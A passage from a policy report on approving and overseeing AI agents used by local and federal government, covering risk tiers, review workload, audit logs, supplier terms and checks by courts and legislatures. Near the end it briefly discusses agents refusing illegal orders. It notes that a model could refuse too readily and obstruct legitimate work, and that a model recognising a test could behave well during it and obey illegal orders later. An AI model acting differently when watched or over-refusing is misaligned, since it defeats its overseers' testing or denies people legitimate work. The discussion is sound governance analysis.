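| **Total** | **1,000** | | **1,925** |

The plan works only if nine agents in ten qualify for the class approval and just one in 100 needs a full review. If 50 agents belonged in the high tier, their reviews alone would take 5,800 hours, or nearly three people's time, and the council would have to vote about once a week.

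Reviewing changes to agents would add more work. If each medium-risk and high-risk agent changed twice a year, and reviewing each change took a quarter of the original review time, the city would need another 940 hours a year, bringing the total to about 1.4 full-time reviewers. San José's five-person privacy and AI team could in theory handle this, though it has other work.

A class approval could cover any agent that reads ordinary office documents without personal data and returns text only to the employee who built it. San Francisco did something similar for simpler software when its Board approved about 30 social media tools on one day.

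Spot checks alone wouldn't be enough to police the low tier. If nine of its 900 agents belonged in a higher tier, a random check of 45 would have only about a 37% chance of finding any of them. The platform itself would have to stop low-tier agents from opening case files or sending emails. Spot checks would then be used to find problems that the software can't recognise.

### What records does later review need?

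Reviewers need a log that the agent cannot edit so that they can investigate mistakes. It should record who started the task, which model the agent used, what permissions it had, what it read, what it did and who approved the result. It should also identify the version of the approval in force, so that reviewers can tell whether the agent exceeded its limits or the limits were too loose.

Federal guidance covers only part of this. The National Archives, which regulates federal record-keeping, issued a memo on AI in August 2026. According to *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026), agencies should keep AI material that they rely on in decisions, use for official business, circulate or add to an agency system. They needn't keep commercial software that they haven't significantly modified, data that they use but the government doesn't own, or material for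 "personal convenience", such as unused query results.

Suppose an agent recommends stopping a claimant's payments because the claimant has moved, and the claimant complains eight months later. The agency should still have the recommendation and the officer's decision. But the supplier may have replaced the model by then, and the commercial address database the agent consulted may have changed. If the agent found two addresses and discarded the correct one, the agency might have deleted that address as an unused result.

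A careful agency could instead decide that the whole search supported an official decision and keep all of it. The National Archives leaves that judgement to each agency, so two agencies could keep very different records of the same agent. For consequential actions, an approval should specify in advance which records to keep. The agency can't store a copy of a commercial model, but it can record the version and save the outside data that the agent consulted.

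Suppliers may resist sharing logs. Some commenters on the General Services Administration's draft clause wanted to exclude system logs and metadata from the definition of data outputs, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. A supplier may reasonably want to protect diagnostic records that reveal how its product works. The agency could let the supplier withhold those records and still require a separate log of what the agent did with the agency's files.

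The records must also last long enough to cover late complaints. The clause's first draft, from March 2026, included a 90-day duty to preserve evidence after security incidents, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2026). Ninety days may be enough to investigate a break-in, but the claimant in the example complained after eight months. But a long-lasting log of people's private files is itself a risk. The agency can reduce this risk by storing references to documents instead of copies wherever the originals will survive, and by recording who looks at the log.

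### Delay, expertise and box-ticking

The biggest drawback of approval may be the wait rather than the work of reviewing. If the benefits agent saved ten minutes on each of 400 files a week, a 13-week wait would lose about 867 hours of staff time, more than seven times the 116 hours that a full review might take. Claimants would also wait longer for decisions. An office could avoid much of this loss by giving the agent narrow permissions first. The agent could summarise files after a medium-tier review while the council considered whether it should have any power over payments.

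Expertise is harder to supply. The GovAI Coalition tells agencies to appoint an "AI Expert" from existing staff, who needn't be an expert yet and can fill other roles too. This lets a small town begin, but someone still learning may not recognise that two permissions that are harmless separately are dangerous together. Cities could share technical reviewers and test results, but each would still have to judge its own permissions, because the same agent might answer questions in one city and issue fines in another.

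Any form can become a box-ticking exercise, as San Francisco's one-sentence annual reports showed, but a form is a stronger check when an answer can stop the project. Under the Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics' *AI Vendor Assessment Plan*, an agency that ticks "no" when asked whether its lawyers have reviewed copyright compliance must get that review before signing the contract. An approval that sets an agent's permissions would have a similar effect, because a permission would stay off if its box were left empty.

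### What if suppliers refuse?

Strict terms can drive suppliers away. Before GSA finalised the federal clause, the Coalition for Government Procurement's *GSA AI Terms and Conditions Comments* (2026) warned of a "chilling effect" on contractors' use of AI. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* also cautions that unrealistic expectations can prolong negotiations or make them fail. Polsky and Doty describe a translation company that refused to reveal its software's accuracy, which the agency needed to compare bids.

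One argument is that governments have more leverage when they ask for the same things, because companies don't want to make a different product for each city. That is probably right for large groups of buyers, but progress has been slow. The GovAI Coalition aimed to collect 200 FactSheets by March 2025. In August 2025 it reported more than 50, although it had grown from about 150 agencies to more than 850. Agencies can evidently join the coalition without insisting that companies complete its forms.

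A government could match its demands on suppliers to the harm a tool could do. It might require only a short FactSheet for a tool that drafts newsletters, but it shouldn't buy an agent that can stop payments unless the supplier will provide action logs. Losing some bidders is a real drawback, but a smaller one than being unable to find out why 200 people lost their rent money.

### Who reviews the officials?

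Approval protects people least when the officials who want an agent also control its review. Under the GovAI handbook, the chief information officer decides whether a review should go to a council committee. San José sends high-risk uses to its council, but the chief information officer, who directs the city's technology projects, also designates the privacy officer who coordinates AI reviews. An agency could reduce this conflict of interest by giving an auditor direct access to the register of agents and the power to send any agent to the council.

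An official could also get approval honestly and then misuse the agent. Misusing public records on a large scale normally requires the help of employees, some of whom might refuse or report it, but an agent could do the work without them. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and colleagues argue that agents in high-stakes settings such as government should refuse to take illegal actions, even when the people they work for order them to.

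Requiring agents to refuse illegal orders would be a valuable condition for buying powerful ones, because it could still work when a reviewer is absent or complicit. But the law is often unclear, and an agent that refused too readily could obstruct legitimate work. A more practical rule would have agents refuse clear violations and send doubtful cases to a lawyer outside the chain of command of the official who gave the order. Testing would be difficult, since a model that recognises a test might refuse an illegal order during it and obey one later.

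A ban on illegal actions still allows many harmful ones. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Coalition Comment on Proposed GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) asked the General Services Administration to refine a draft licence for "any lawful" government purpose so that the licence wouldn't undermine civil rights. A bill in the California Legislature's 2023–2024 session proposed that the state's risk assessments consider known potential misuses of an automated system. A reviewer could ask what a manager with the worst intentions could do with the permissions requested for an agent, and remove any that the job doesn't need.

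Suppliers sometimes restrict how officials use AI too, but governments can replace those suppliers. ExecutiveGov reported that in early 2026 the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's Claude amid a dispute over the company's limits on how it could be used. A judge later ruled that the administration's attempts to punish and ban the company were unlawful, according to FedScoop. The public needs limits that still apply when an agency changes supplier.

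### Courts, inspectors general and legislatures

Some officials would prefer to let agencies adopt agents quickly and correct abuses afterwards. Later checks have the important advantage of dealing with what an agent did rather than what someone predicted it would do. A court can also order a remedy for a particular person, which an approval board usually can't.

But courts are slow. The San Francisco auditors note that courts took four years to settle whether federal agents had acted legally in tracking a suspect's car by GPS for 28 days. They count 11 years for a case about alleged secret recordings in mosques, in which the government invoked state secrets. An AI agent that handled 100 cases every working day would handle about 100,000 in four years.

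Courts also ask whether a use is lawful, which is a narrower question than whether it is wise. In *United States v. Tuggle*, judges allowed 18 months of camera surveillance of a suspect's home without a warrant, though they were uneasy about where such surveillance might lead. A council that shared their unease could have refused or limited a similar use by its own police.

Inspectors general can find patterns across thousands of cases that no single claimant would notice, but they usually can't switch an agent off. Legislatures can stop an agent by banning a use or cutting its funding, as San Diego's council did when it ended the city's use of Flock's cameras. But legislatures rarely follow individual systems closely and may not know that an agent exists. A public register would help both inspectors general and legislatures, as would a rule like San José's, which requires staff to report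 harm from AI within 24 hours of discovering it.

These checks would work better if agencies had to write down an agent's limits in advance. If the approval forbids suspending payments, an inspector can search the log for suspensions and a court can see that the office broke its own rule. Without an approval, the office can argue that the agent did what its manager wanted.

How much review an agent needs before approval should therefore depend partly on whether anyone could notice and fix its mistakes. An agent that moves people down a waiting list without telling them may need as much review as one that stops rent payments, because those people may never know they have something to appeal.
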